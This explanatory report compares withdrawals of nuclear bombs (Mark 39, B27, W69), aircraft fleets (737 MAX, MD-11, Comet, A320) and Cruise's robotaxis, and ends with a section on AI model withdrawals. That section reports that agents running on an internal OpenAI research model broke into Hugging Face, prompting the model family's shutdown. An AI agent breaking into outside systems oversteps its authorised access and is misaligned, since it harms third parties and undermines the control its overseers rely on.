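In 1962 another bomb, the B27, came off deployment, although no B27 accident had prompted the move. Sandia was studying whether radio and radar signals from friendly forces could set off the small explosive devices that weapons used to close switches or start batteries. The work became more urgent after the Navy reported that rocket motors had fired on a non-nuclear missile attached to an aircraft on a carrier's deck, and Stevens helped to speed up the research. Once Sandia had established that signals of a realistic strength could trigger such devices, an emergency search of the entire nuclear stockpile began, to find any weapon in which this might lead to a nuclear detonation.

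The search found one, the B27. Its main safing device, between the high-voltage batteries and the firing unit, was one of these small explosives, so the wrong signal might have removed the protection. The bombs went into storage immediately. Engineers then redesigned the circuit around a relay that such signals could not operate.

The B27's users had a harder wait than the Mark 39's, at least at first, because they lost the bomb before its replacement part existed, while the Alt 197 kit was ready when the Mark 39s came off deployment. Stevens gave no numbers or dates for the B27's return either. He did write that retrofits like this one began with the weapon's designers rather than with a fault the military had discovered. That is weak evidence that Sandia or the AEC also asked for the Mark 39's withdrawal in 1961, because Stevens left Alt 197 out of his list of earlier safety programmes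 of this kind.

The two cases differ most in what prompted officials to take the bombs out of service. By January 1960 reviewers had judged the Mark 39's switch worth replacing, but aircraft kept carrying bombs with the old switch until one crashed. Two years later, laboratory findings were enough for officials to withdraw the B27. The Goldsboro crash may have made officials quicker to act, but the hazards were also different. The Mark 39's reliance on safing pins became dangerous only in an unusual event such as a break-up in flight, while a B27 might have been exposed to strong radar on any day of routine military operations.

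## Did the modification work, and were later weapons treated the same way?

Forty-nine days after Goldsboro, another B-52 crashed with two Mark 39 Mod 2 bombs aboard. Both had the new Alt 197 switch, set to "safe". Neither bomb exploded, but the low-voltage battery in one started, which the switch was supposed to prevent. No known document shows a second withdrawal of the type. Responses to later weapons varied widely. Sandia's doubts about one warhead led to an immediate recall, while another stayed on alert bombers for about sixteen years after Sandia's first formal warning.

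### The Yuba City crash

The bomber left Mather Air Force Base, near Sacramento, on a flight meant to last about a day. Hot air poured into the cockpit and the crew could not shut it off. After 14 hours a window panel shattered. The crew descended to 12,000 feet, where the engines burned fuel faster. On 14 March 1961 the aircraft ran out of fuel about two miles behind the tanker that had come to meet it. All eight men bailed out safely. The bomber crashed in a barley field about 15 miles west of Yuba City, California.

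The aircraft hit the ground in a normal flying attitude at 200 to 250 miles an hour, according to the Defense Atomic Support Agency, and the bombs came loose on impact or shortly afterwards. The rods had come out of both bombs and both timers had started. One bomb's low-voltage battery pack had fired, but the high-voltage batteries had not started in either bomb.

The agency thought the probable cause was a short circuit in a cable. It suspected that the shock of the impact made the bomb's generator produce a pulse, which reached the battery through "one of the possible random short circuits". The new switch stayed open, as it should have, but the current went around it.

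The agency still concluded that "all design safety features of the bombs performed adequately". That is a fair judgement of the outcome, because a live low-voltage battery could not fire the bomb without several further steps, and by then the impact had badly damaged the high explosive in both bombs.

The Yuba City crash was also a poor test of what Alt 197 was for. At Goldsboro, the dangerous bomb came down under a parachute with its wiring largely intact, and its battery was live for most of the fall. At Yuba City, the bombs hit the ground with the aircraft, and the short circuit probably happened on impact. In a repeat of Goldsboro, a short circuit on landing would have come too late to charge the firing unit before the nose hit the ground. Alt 197 would therefore probably have kept the parachuted bomb's battery dead during the fall, although this is an inference that no later crash tested.

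But "adequately" overstates how well the new switch worked, because the battery activated in one of the two bombs. The other bomb's battery did not activate, but the agency did not record whether that bomb's generator had produced a pulse for the switch to stop. The crash therefore provides one clear case of the protection being bypassed and none of it working. Officials had made this protection the condition for returning the bombs to service.

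There is no sign that they reconsidered. The agency listed no corrective measure after the crash. Stevens described a later recall as at least the fifth time the weapons laboratories had insisted on correcting one of their own designs even though this meant red-lining a weapon. His list of earlier cases includes the Mark 39's switch retrofit but no second Mark 39 restriction. The list strengthens the case that the laboratories, rather than the Air Force, pressed for the 1961 withdrawal.

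One guess is that the bombs stayed in service because nobody had a better switch to offer. Another is that any bomb with similar wiring might have had a random short circuit, so withdrawing only the Mark 39 would have left the wider danger in place.

### What Alt 197 left open

The new switch protected the bomb only while it stayed on "safe". If the switch moved to "arm", the bomb would behave much as it would in a real attack.

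Switches of this kind did move by accident. The Defense Atomic Support Agency reported that in the autumn of 1960, somebody testing another mechanism on a newly loaded Mark 7 bomb also set its arm/safe switch to "arm". The bomb's nuclear component was not installed. The following spring, a crew loaded two incompatible training bombs into one Navy aircraft and saw smoke when they turned on the power. The arm/safe switch in one bomb had stopped about halfway. When someone turned the switch, a tester showed that the bomb was armed with the pointer closer to "safe", and safe with the pointer closer to "arm". The pointer on a switch that had moved could therefore mislead the people checking it.

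The Air Force had already added a second control in the cockpit, the T-380 readiness switch, because safety experts thought it was "too easy to arm a bomb", as the National Security Archive notes. The switch required another crew member to confirm the decision to arm it. The Yuba City aircraft had this switch. It made one person's mistake less dangerous, but it could not stop stray current that entered the wiring between the cockpit and the bomb.

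Ordinary 28-volt current could therefore still operate the switch, and current could still bypass it after an impact. Improving the same switch would not have solved either problem.

### A different kind of switch

In July 1966 Bob Peurifoy, a Sandia engineer, proposed safing devices that would respond only to a unique signal. The aircraft would send a particular series of pulses instead of a steady voltage. A crossed wire can easily supply 28 volts, but it is extremely unlikely to produce the right pattern of pulses.

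Two years later, after a B-52 carrying nuclear bombs crashed in Greenland, Sandia set up a department under Stevens to find a new approach to safety. The Pentagon had just required that an accident involving a weapon have no more than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a nuclear detonation. Stevens distrusted such numbers because there was so little accident data. His staff tried to trace every way a fairly simple circuit could fail, using a hypothetical electric stove so that the work would not be secret. They found far too many paths to examine, even with Sandia's fastest computer.

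They decided instead to build a weapon whose response to an accident would be simple enough to predict. The idea, which they had worked out by mid-1969, has three parts:

- **Exclusion region:** A barrier surrounds the parts needed to fire the detonators, so that stray current outside it cannot reach them.
- **Strong links:** These switches are the only way through the barrier. They are tough enough to stay open in a crash or fire, and close only when they receive the right signal.
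- **Weak links:** These are parts that the weapon needs in order to fire. They are designed to fail in a fire before the strong links do, leaving the weapon unable to detonate.

In principle, this solves both problems that Alt 197 left. A stray 28-volt current cannot close a strong link because it has the wrong pattern. A short circuit in a cable outside the exclusion region cannot bypass the strong link because the barrier separates the cable from the components inside. The design still depends on the barrier surviving and on the weak links failing first, but engineers can test those claims on hardware without predicting every possible short circuit.

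In laboratory tests between 1969 and 1972, Sandia heated the plastics that protected circuit boards in weapons. The plastics charred and began to conduct electricity. For every combination of board and plastic tested, the engineers had to expect short circuits within some range of temperatures and heating times. Circuit diagrams, which show wires as separate, were therefore a poor guide to what would happen in a fire.

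A board from the W72, a warhead for the Walleye guided bomb, was among those that failed in a related test, which passed a very high current through a ground circuit. The factory had made about five W72s, which the military had received but not yet deployed. Sandia's managers immediately urged the government to stop production and recall them. Engineers added fuses to the recalled warheads and to those built later. The recall was much easier than withdrawing the Mark 39 because no commander was relying on the W72s.

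The new devices could not protect a weapon if its users bypassed them. The B61-5 bomb was the first with the new safety hardware, but the ageing F-4 fighters that would carry it for NATO had no equipment for sending the unique signal in flight. Stevens wanted the loading crew to send the signal on the ground as late as possible. The Air Force instead chose to have crews use a bypass switch on the bomb's case when they loaded it, so these bombs stood on alert in peacetime without one of their two protections against accidental nuclear detonation.

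### The Fowler letter

The tests also cast doubt on older weapons already in service. On 15 November 1974, Sandia vice president Glenn Fowler set out the laboratory's concerns in a letter titled *Safety of Aircraft Delivered Nuclear Weapons Now in Stockpile*. He sent it to Major General Ernest Graves, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission's division for military applications.

According to Stevens's summary of the letter, Fowler recommended retiring or retrofitting seven types of weapon over the next ten years and replacing four others with new ones. This would have left all eleven types either gone or protected by strong and weak links. In the meantime, Fowler wanted the Secretary of Defense to be told of the risks of quick reaction alert, in which armed aircraft waited on the ground ready to take off, and wanted such alerts limited to missions "absolutely required for national security reasons".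 This was milder than the red-lining of 1961 because it left the weapons deployed and allowed alerts that the government considered essential.

The first resistance had come from inside Sandia. In February 1974, Peurifoy and Fowler arranged a briefing for the laboratory's senior managers on a plan to retrofit four older bombs. Some managers were indifferent and others opposed it. Two vice presidents argued that a retrofit would suggest that Sandia had been imperfect, that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones anyway, and that the money would be better spent on research. They won the argument. In April, Peurifoy and Fowler took the plan to Graves, who listened but did not support it. The letter followed seven months later.

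At Sandia in 1955, Don Cotter had wanted more switches in sealed-pit bombs than the Mark 39 got. By now he was the senior Pentagon official for nuclear weapons. Cotter and Graves visited Sandia and saw burned and crushed weapon parts from tests and real accidents. Stevens wrote that they reacted "so angrily to the briefing that their comments defied reason". Stevens supported the safety programme and had helped to build it, so this is one side's account. Sandia kept showing people the damaged parts, and about 5,000 had seen them by 1990.

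The government's main response was to order a study of the whole stockpile, which began in 1975. A study was reasonable, because eleven types of weapon had different faults and uses, but Stevens regarded the demand for detailed studies as mostly a way to delay. The Department of Energy, which had taken over the weapons laboratories, did not send the Pentagon a plan for improving the stockpile until September 1978. The Pentagon agreed with the goal in March 1979 but preferred replacing weapons to modifying them, and would accept retrofits only if they did not interfere with the production of new weapons. It approved two retrofit programmes, asked for more study of ten other weapons and wanted to leave out another 17. Three retrofits eventually went ahead, and changes in deployment or early retirement met the goal for six weapons.

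### The W69 missile warhead

The W69 was a warhead for the Short-Range Attack Missile (SRAM-A), which B-52s carried. Stevens dated the dispute over the W69's safety to about the time of the Fowler letter. Several projects to replace the missile, and one to upgrade the warhead, ended early, so the argument that new weapons would solve the problem did not hold for the W69.

In February 1988 Peurifoy invited Troy Wade, the acting head of the Department of Energy's weapons programmes, to bring the Nuclear Weapons Council, which coordinated nuclear weapons policy between the Energy and Defense departments, to Sandia for a briefing. Wade did not reply. Sandia's president, Irwin Welber, raised the problem in person with the Department of Energy's undersecretary, who agreed it was serious and passed it back to Wade. Early in 1989, shortly before leaving Sandia, Welber signed another warning. The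 draft was addressed to the undersecretary, but Welber softened it and sent it to Wade, hoping to preserve good relations. Wade did not reply to that warning either.

The dispute began to progress that April because Senator John Glenn, who was in New Mexico to help another senator's campaign, spent half a day at Sandia. After hearing Peurifoy, Glenn asked whether James Watkins, the new Secretary of Energy, knew about the problem, and offered to raise it with him. Gordon Moe, a consultant who had led a review of the department's safety management, then briefed both Watkins and Dick Cheney, the new Secretary of Defense.

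The matter was still unsettled that autumn, when a new safety committee of the Nuclear Weapons Council ordered a study of the W69. Robert Barker, a Pentagon official who helped chair the committee, required the study to calculate specific probabilities. Sandia had long held that a weapon's behaviour in an accident was too unpredictable for such calculations. The Energy Department's representative on an earlier safety group had already concluded, without using probabilities, that the W69 did not meet the standards.

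During weapons budget hearings in the spring of 1990, members of Congress asked the directors of the three weapons laboratories about the W69, and all three expressed concern. On 25 May the *Washington Post* reported their testimony and the Pentagon's decision to keep the missile on alert. In early June the House Armed Services Committee appointed three physicists, led by Sidney Drell, to examine the safety of the stockpile. At about the same time, Cheney ordered the missiles temporarily removed from the alert bombers. In July the joint study found the missile's safety inadequate, and on 9 December Cheney permanently banned loading it on alert bombers in peacetime.

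Cheney gave the temporary order before the Drell panel had done its work and made it permanent shortly before the panel's report came out, so the result should not be credited to the panel. In the report's summary for the U.S. Congress, the panel described the removal as a step the government had already taken, and the risk as an accident that could scatter plutonium or "even generate a nuclear yield".

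The laboratory directors' role is harder to judge. Stevens called it "nonsensical" to think they had triggered the decision, and he had heard that the questions caught them unprepared. But their testimony could have mattered even if they hadn't planned it, because it put their concern on the public record, and the newspaper could then contrast it with the Pentagon's decision.

The timing suggests that publicity was decisive. Cheney had heard the technical argument in private months earlier, but the missile had stayed on alert. The temporary order came about two weeks after the newspaper story and before the joint study was complete. Glenn's visit also mattered because it bypassed officials who had not relayed the problem. Cheney's reasons are not known, so this is an inference from the order of events.

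### Why was the Mark 39 withdrawn so much faster?

The difference in delay depends partly on the starting date. For the W69, sixteen years passed between the Fowler letter and the permanent ban. The date of the Mark 39 order is unknown, but it came less than six years after the crash, because the whole type had left service by the end of 1966. The Mark 39 delay is about a year longer if we count from the approval of Alt 197 in January 1960, since unmodified bombs were still flying a year later and were grounded only after the crash.

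The ready-made Alt 197 kit probably helped. In 1974 Sandia had only a general design for safer weapons. Engineers would still have had to adapt it to each type, and factories to make the parts. But a ready fix was not essential. The B27 bomb went into storage in 1962, before its new part existed, and Cheney's order did not wait for a new warhead.

The Goldsboro accident also made the danger hard to dispute, because engineers could examine two real bombs. The case against the W69 relied more on laboratory tests and on the argument that nobody could predict how its wiring would behave. Critics could respond by asking for a numerical estimate of the risk. But laboratory evidence had been enough for the B27 and the W72. Sandia could point to a specific circuit in each of those weapons, whereas Fowler's letter questioned a large part of the arsenal at once.

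This made the restriction more disruptive for the military. SAC could replace the Mark 39 with other bombs, but limiting alerts for many types of weapon would have weakened a force that was supposed to be ready at all times. By 1990 the Cold War was ending, and losing one type of missile from peacetime alert probably mattered less. The 1990 order was also narrower than the one in 1961 because it still allowed crews to load the missile in a crisis. No known document shows how much weight Cheney gave to either point.

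Limits were easier to impose before a weapon was deployed. In 1972 an Army safety committee found that the design of a new missile-defence system, Safeguard, could not be relied on to prevent a nuclear detonation in an accident. The Army objected, but the Pentagon ordered a special investigation, and engineers found a single electrical fault that could have fired the launch circuits of one of the system's missiles. They fixed what they could before deployment. Because some problems remained, a new rule required the warhead to stay disconnected until crews were about to lower the missile into its silo. The rule made operations more difficult, but it did not take away anything the Army already had.

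Sandia could recommend a restriction but could not order one for weapons in military hands. Stevens thought the Pentagon's side could outvote the Energy Department five to one on the safety committee that considered the W69. The dispute ended only when the Secretary of Defense acted. We do not know who ordered the Mark 39 into storage, so we cannot tell whether that person had more authority than the officials of the 1970s and 1980s or was more willing to use it.

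## How do aviation and driverless-car operators return a grounded fleet to service?

Civil aviation regulators publish the orders that ground a fleet and the terms for releasing it. We therefore usually know who grounded an airliner fleet, how many aircraft were affected and exactly what each one needed before it could fly again. The Mark 39 record lacks these details. Cruise, a driverless-car company owned by General Motors, provides a case similar to those in aviation.

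The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates flying in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does so in most of Europe. Both can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order about what airlines must do to a type of aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American accidents but cannot ground aircraft.

| Fleet | Trigger | Who stopped it | Vehicles covered | Conditions for return | Time out of service |
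|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Havilland Comet, January 1954 | One aircraft broke up in flight | BOAC, a British airline | BOAC's Comets | About 60 modifications | 10 weeks |
| Boeing 737 MAX, March 2019 | Two crashes | The FAA, after regulators elsewhere | 387 worldwide | New software, wiring changes, pilot training, checks on each aircraft | 20 months |
| Boeing 737-9, January 2024 | One panel blew out in flight | Alaska Airlines, then the FAA | 171 | Inspection of each aircraft, with repairs where needed | Almost three weeks |
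| MD-11, November 2025 | One crash | UPS, then the FAA | 167 in the US, including related models | New bearings, repeated inspections | Six months for the first aircraft |
| Airbus A320 family, November 2025 | One flight upset | EASA and the FAA, after a warning from Airbus | About 6,000 | Return to an earlier flight-control computer or its software | A few hours for newer aircraft |
| Cruise, October 2023 | One injured pedestrian | California, then Cruise | The whole driverless fleet | Corrected software, state approval | Driverless service never resumed |

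BOAC, Alaska Airlines and UPS all grounded their aircraft before a regulator required it. The conditions for return were inspection, repair, retraining, rollback and restored trust, and most of these fleets had to meet more than one.

### Inspection

On 5 January 2024, a door plug blew out of the cabin wall of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an emergency exit opening when an airline doesn't need the exit. Nobody died. Alaska grounded its 737-9s that night, and the next day the FAA grounded 171 aircraft with the same kind of panel.

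The FAA first had airlines inspect 40 aircraft and used the results to finalize a procedure, which it approved on 24 January. Mechanics had to examine the bolts, guide tracks and fittings around each plug, retighten the fasteners and repair any damage. An aircraft could fly again as soon as it passed. By then Alaska and United had found loose parts on other aircraft, so the fault extended beyond the one that had failed.

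Many 737-9s were already flying again when the NTSB reported on 6 February that four bolts meant to hold the plug in place had apparently been missing when the aircraft left Boeing's factory. Mechanics could check whether a plug was properly bolted without knowing what had gone wrong at the factory. But inspecting finished aircraft could not stop the factory from repeating the mistake, so the FAA separately refused to let Boeing increase production of the 737 MAX family, which includes the 737-9.

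The MD-11 order also began with inspection, but at first nobody knew what to look for. On 4 November 2025, the left engine and its pylon, the structure that joins the engine to the wing, tore off a UPS MD-11 freighter as it took off from Louisville, Kentucky. Homendy (2026) reports in *Opening Remarks at the NTSB Investigative Hearing on UPS Flight 2976* that three crew members and 12 people on the ground died. Three days later, Boeing recommended that all three operators suspend MD-11 flights, and UPS grounded its fleet, as Air Cargo News reported. The FAA made the grounding compulsory on 8 November.

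Within another week the FAA added the MD-10 and DC-10, older models with a similar pylon, to the grounding. Its directive, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025), banned flight until operators had inspected and corrected each aircraft by a method an FAA manager had approved. It set no date for a return to service, and the FAA said the cause was still under investigation. In an internal memo, Western Global, a small cargo airline that relied on the MD-11, warned of an "undeterminable period" and said it was furloughing pilots, according to Bloomberg Government's *MD-11 Grounding After Crash May Linger on 'Invasive' Checks* (2025).

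UPS soon inspected its 26 remaining MD-11s. Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026) reports that the crash of Flight 2976 began with a cracked bearing in the pylon, and that UPS found the same part fractured on three of the 26. About one aircraft in nine had therefore reached the first stage of the same failure. This finding strongly supports the FAA's decision to ground the type on the evidence of a single crash.

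### Repair

Each MD-11 pylon hangs partly from two metal loops, called lugs, with a bearing inside them. Cracks started in a lubricant groove in the bearing's outer ring. When the ring broke, the load on the lugs changed, and they could crack too. Boeing had calculated that if one lug broke the other would hold, but at Louisville both broke.

In early May 2026, the FAA approved Boeing's repair protocol, which required airlines to fit new bearings and inspect them more often. The aviation website Flying411 (2026) adds that each aircraft needed a test flight before it could carry freight. FedEx flew its first repaired MD-11 on 9 May and put two back into commercial service the next day, before the NTSB held its public hearing on the crash. Vasile (2026), in *FedEx*, reported that four were flying by late June. Most of the company's 29 were flying by the end of September.

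Others drew different conclusions from the same evidence. UPS retired its MD-11s in January instead of waiting for a repair. In April, Kentucky congressman McGarvey (2026) urged the FAA to ground the type permanently. Western Global resumed flights in May.

On 25 November 2026 a FedEx MD-11 ran off the end of a runway in Miami, in rain and with a tailwind (Ryan, *FedEx MD-11 Overruns Runway in Miami*, 2026). Neither crew member was hurt. The NTSB is investigating, and nothing published so far connects the overrun to the pylons. A week later FedEx still planned to phase out the MD-11 by 2032 (BNN Bloomberg, *FedEx orders 16 Boeing cargo jets ahead of MD-11 retirement*, 2026).

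The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner to carry passengers, returned to service before investigators knew why one had crashed. On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba, and all 35 people aboard died. BOAC, Britain's state-owned overseas airline, stopped its Comet flights. Another Comet had broken up near Calcutta the previous May, but investigators had blamed a violent storm. Most of the Elba wreckage was still on the seabed, so a committee could do little more than list what might have gone wrong. Fire seemed the most likely cause. Engineers made about 60 modifications to address the possible causes, including better protection for fuel lines and tanks, and passenger flights resumed on 23 March.

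Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples with 21 people aboard. None of the modifications had dealt with the real fault, metal fatigue in the pressurised cabin. This time the British government withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness. Engineers at Farnborough put a whole Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure to imitate flights. The cabin split at the corner of an opening after the equivalent of 3,057 flights, including the 1,221 the aircraft had actually flown. The first version of the Comet never returned to airline service. A redesigned one with a stronger cabin began carrying passengers in October 1958.

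The 60 changes could only protect against causes that somebody had thought of. Test flights could not have revealed the mistake. The Elba aircraft had made about 1,290 pressurised flights and the Naples aircraft about 900, so a few successful flights after the modifications were almost no evidence about fatigue. A test flight can show that mechanics have put an aircraft back together properly, but not that a slow or rare fault has gone.

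The fault in the 737 MAX was much better understood. Two new aircraft crashed within five months, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when it detected that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single false reading could make it push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots struggled to pull up.

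In *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), the FAA required new software for the flight-control computers. MCAS now needs readings from both sensors. If the readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight. It can act only once each time it detects a steep angle, and it can't move the tail further than the pilots can counter with the control column alone.

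Some commenters on the draft directive, including families of the Ethiopian Airlines victims, questioned whether MCAS should remain on the aircraft. Others wanted a version that would keep working after a failure. The FAA replied that a system has to survive a single failure only if the aircraft cannot fly and land safely without it. Its tests had shown that the MAX could do so without MCAS. Switching MCAS off was therefore an acceptable response to a bad sensor, although the aircraft would then handle differently in rare conditions.

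Airlines also had to separate certain wires, test the sensors and make a readiness flight with each aircraft. FAA staff reviewed each aircraft built during the grounding in person, according to the agency's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020). The FAA cleared the 737 MAX to return to service on 18 November 2020, while Ethiopia was still investigating the second crash. By then the FAA had Ethiopia's interim report and Indonesia's full report on the first crash. A panel that included experts from NASA and the Air Force had also reviewed the redesign.

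Other regulators did not have to accept the FAA's judgement. EASA (2020) declined to adopt the American directive and proposed its own conditions. In *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020), the FAA said it would act to keep foreign-registered aircraft out of American airspace if their home regulators did not require the new design or an equally safe alternative.

### Retraining

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA let the MAX keep flying but ordered a change to the flight manual that told crews what to do if the tail surface began to move without their command. The procedure relied on pilots to recognise and correct the problem while several misleading warnings distracted them. The new instructions were not enough to prevent a second crash, of an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, about four months later.

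In 2020 the regulators added pilot training to the repair. The FAA and its counterparts in Europe, Canada and Brazil watched airline pilots with varied experience use the new procedures and concluded that MAX pilots needed special training, including sessions in a full flight simulator. The trials also led the FAA to simplify one emergency checklist. Steve Dickson, the head of the FAA, took the recommended training and then flew the aircraft for two hours. His flight may have reassured passengers, but it was much weaker evidence than the trials with ordinary crews.

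FedEx's MD-11 pilots also had to take a three-day refresher course before they returned, because they had not flown the type for six months. The course was unrelated to the bearing, which no pilot could have kept from failing in flight. A long suspension can create its own risk, and some conditions for return exist only to deal with that risk.

### Rollback

On 30 October 2025, an Airbus A320 on JetBlue flight 1230 pitched nose-down without a command from the crew. The aircraft diverted to Tampa, Florida, where some passengers went to hospital. Airbus traced the likely problem to a computer called the ELAC, which helps move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. It found that intense solar radiation could corrupt the computer's data, according to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* (2025). EASA (2026) later confirmed that a software update had introduced the vulnerability.

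On 28 November EASA ordered airlines to replace the newer version, L104, with the earlier L103+. After 29 November, an affected aircraft could not fly until this was done, except for up to three flights without passengers to reach a repair site. The FAA issued a matching order. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025) noted that this did not ground the type, because aircraft without the suspect version could keep flying. The rollback took a few hours at most on newer aircraft, but some older ones needed new hardware.

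EASA acted while the evidence about the mechanism was still preliminary. Even in July 2026, *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) described the computer only as a "possible contributing factor". This was enough for a rollback because airlines had long experience with L103+ and the vulnerability had arrived with its successor. The directive also let airlines use any later version that Airbus had approved, except L104, so the rollback could be temporary.

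The Airbus software change was quick to carry out, but deciding to make it took longer. The suspect version stayed in use for 29 days after the JetBlue flight while Airbus investigated. The FAA grounded the MD-11 within four days of the Louisville crash, before it knew the cause, and then took six months to clear it to fly again. The crash was far more severe than the JetBlue incident, which probably explains much of the difference in urgency.

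### Restored trust

Cruise fixed its software faster than Boeing fixed the MAX, but its driverless service never returned. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

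The next day, Cruise employees met officials of California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issued the company's driverless permits. According to the DMV, the video shown at the meeting ended when the car first stopped, and officials learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole video. It then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm concluded that employees had tried to let the video "speak for itself" without pointing out the dragging, and that poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. It blamed bad leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that anyone had set out to mislead them.

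The DMV suspended the permits on 24 October, eleven days after it received the full video. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The suspension had no end date, and Cruise would have to satisfy the DMV to get the permits back. Two days later, Cruise halted its driverless cars across the country.

In early November Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay still after a similar collision. It estimated that the old software might cause a serious injury of this kind once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its driverless cars had travelled only about 5 million miles, so driving that far again without an injury would have been little evidence that the correction worked. Engineers could test the correction much more directly by recreating the collision in simulation.

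The recall addressed the DMV's first reason for the suspension but not its second. Cruise spent 2024 slowly restarting in a few cities with people behind the wheel. In September it agreed to pay a $1.5 million federal penalty for crash reports that omitted the dragging. In November it admitted to prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and agreed to pay another $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December.

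It is hard to say how much the incomplete disclosure contributed to this outcome. The DMV might have suspended the permits even if Cruise had described the dragging at the first meeting, perhaps sooner than it did. General Motors also gave commercial reasons, including the cost of expanding the service and growing competition. But the omission clearly made returning harder, because regulators who doubted the company's account of one crash also had reason to doubt its evidence that the cars were ready.

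Poor disclosure had a different effect on the two Boeing types, because it came before the accidents and helped to hide the danger. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived an FAA group about when MCAS could operate. That group set training requirements for the MAX, and as a result of the deception, pilot manuals and training materials did not mention the system. An accurate account might have led to better training, or to closer scrutiny of the design, before either crash.

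With the MD-11, the problem seems to have been fragmented reporting and misjudgement. The NTSB found ten earlier failures of the bearing. According to Aviation Week, operators had reported seven of these to Boeing and four to the FAA, with only two reported to both and one to neither. Boeing classified a 2007 case as "not a safety issue". An FAA adviser testified that the agency's safety process never received the information that a lug had cracked in that case.

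Boeing redesigned the bearing without the groove and in 2008 recommended the new version. But its letters to airlines left out the damage to the lugs, and UPS decided it did not need to act. The NTSB found that the 2011 letter did not prohibit the old part. As with the Mark 39 and Alt 197, aircraft were still flying with the old part long after a better one existed. In 2014 Boeing asked to delay the first advanced inspection of the lugs from 19,900 flights to 29,260, and the FAA agreed, although the lug that cracked in 2007 had made only 6,058 flights.

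Regulators can restore trust in a manufacturer in stages and measure the results. When the MAX returned to service, the FAA itself issued the airworthiness certificates for new aircraft, a job it had previously delegated to Boeing. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of them again, with the company and the agency taking alternate weeks. Over eight months the two found comparable production problems, and on 20 July 2026 the FAA handed the work back fully (FAA, 2026). By then the aircraft had been back in service for more than five years. The comparison suggests that Boeing's inspectors were about as strict as the government's, at least while they knew the FAA was checking. However, both could have missed the same faults.

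### How much of the cause has to be known?

For officials, knowing "the cause" can mean knowing which part failed, when the fault appeared, how it leads to an accident or why the organisation let it through. Each condition for returning a fleet to service depends on a different kind of knowledge.

| Condition | What officials need to know | Does it require a known cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Which part fails and how to recognise a sound one | No, but the location of the fault must be clear |
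| Rollback | That the earlier version lacks the fault | No |
| Repair | How the fault leads to an accident | Yes |
| Retraining | What the crew will face and how they can respond | Yes, if it is meant to deal with the fault |
| Restored trust | What the company knew, and whether its reports are now reliable | Not the technical cause, but the reason for the poor reporting |

As with the Mark 39, no inspector could have separated safe Cruise cars from dangerous ones, because they all ran the same software. The Comet had no earlier version to go back to, and nobody knew where to inspect it, so the only safe choice was to keep it on the ground until the cause was known.

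Engineers need to know how an accident happened before they can fix a fleet, but they don't need to wait for the investigation to finish. The FAA released the MAX and the MD-11 while investigators were still working, because engineers could already explain how a false sensor reading on the MAX and a cracked bearing on the MD-11 had led to crashes. In March 1954 nobody could give such an explanation for the Comet, so even a long list of modifications could not ensure that the fault had been fixed.

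## When have AI developers withdrawn or held back a model?

AI developers have removed features, reversed updates and held back models, but none appears to have taken a whole family of released models out of service after an incident. The closest case was in July 2026, when OpenAI shut down a family of models used only by its own researchers after agents running on one of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is a model set up to carry out tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a command line.

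| Case | Kind | Who decided | Time out of use | Condition for return | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, March 2023 | Withdrawal in one country | Italy's data protection authority | Four weeks | A published list | Privacy notices, objection form, age question |
| Images of people in Gemini, February 2024 | Feature removal | Google | Six months | Improvement and testing | New image model, tighter limits |
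| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Rollback | OpenAI | Never returned | None | Earlier version restored |
| Grok's text replies on X, July 2025 | Feature removal | xAI | Days | None published | Faulty instructions removed |
| Grok's edits of real people, January 2026 | Feature removal | xAI, under government pressure | No end date given | None published | Not applicable |
| OpenAI's long-running model, 2026 | Withdrawal from internal use | OpenAI | Not published | Better safeguards | More training, monitoring, limited access |
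| OpenAI's research family, July 2026 | Withdrawal from internal use | OpenAI | No known return | Separate review of each use | Not applicable |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Release hold | OpenAI | Never released | Internal safety standard | GPT-6.2 Astra released instead |
| Anthropic's new frontier models, November 2026 | Release hold | Anthropic | Continuing in early December | Better misuse filters | Not applicable |

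### Features, updates and one country

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It cited a recent leak of user information, the lack of a legal basis for training on personal data, ChatGPT's false statements about people, and missing age checks. OpenAI responded by blocking access to ChatGPT from Italy. About two weeks later, the Garante published its conditions. Some were due by the end of April and others, such as a full age-verification system, later in the year.

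OpenAI restored access in Italy on 28 April, adding a fuller privacy notice, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and a question about the user's age. It said it could not yet correct false statements about a person, so it offered to delete the data instead. The restored model could therefore still make false statements about people. Most of the conditions concerned the service around the model, and OpenAI could meet those in four weeks.

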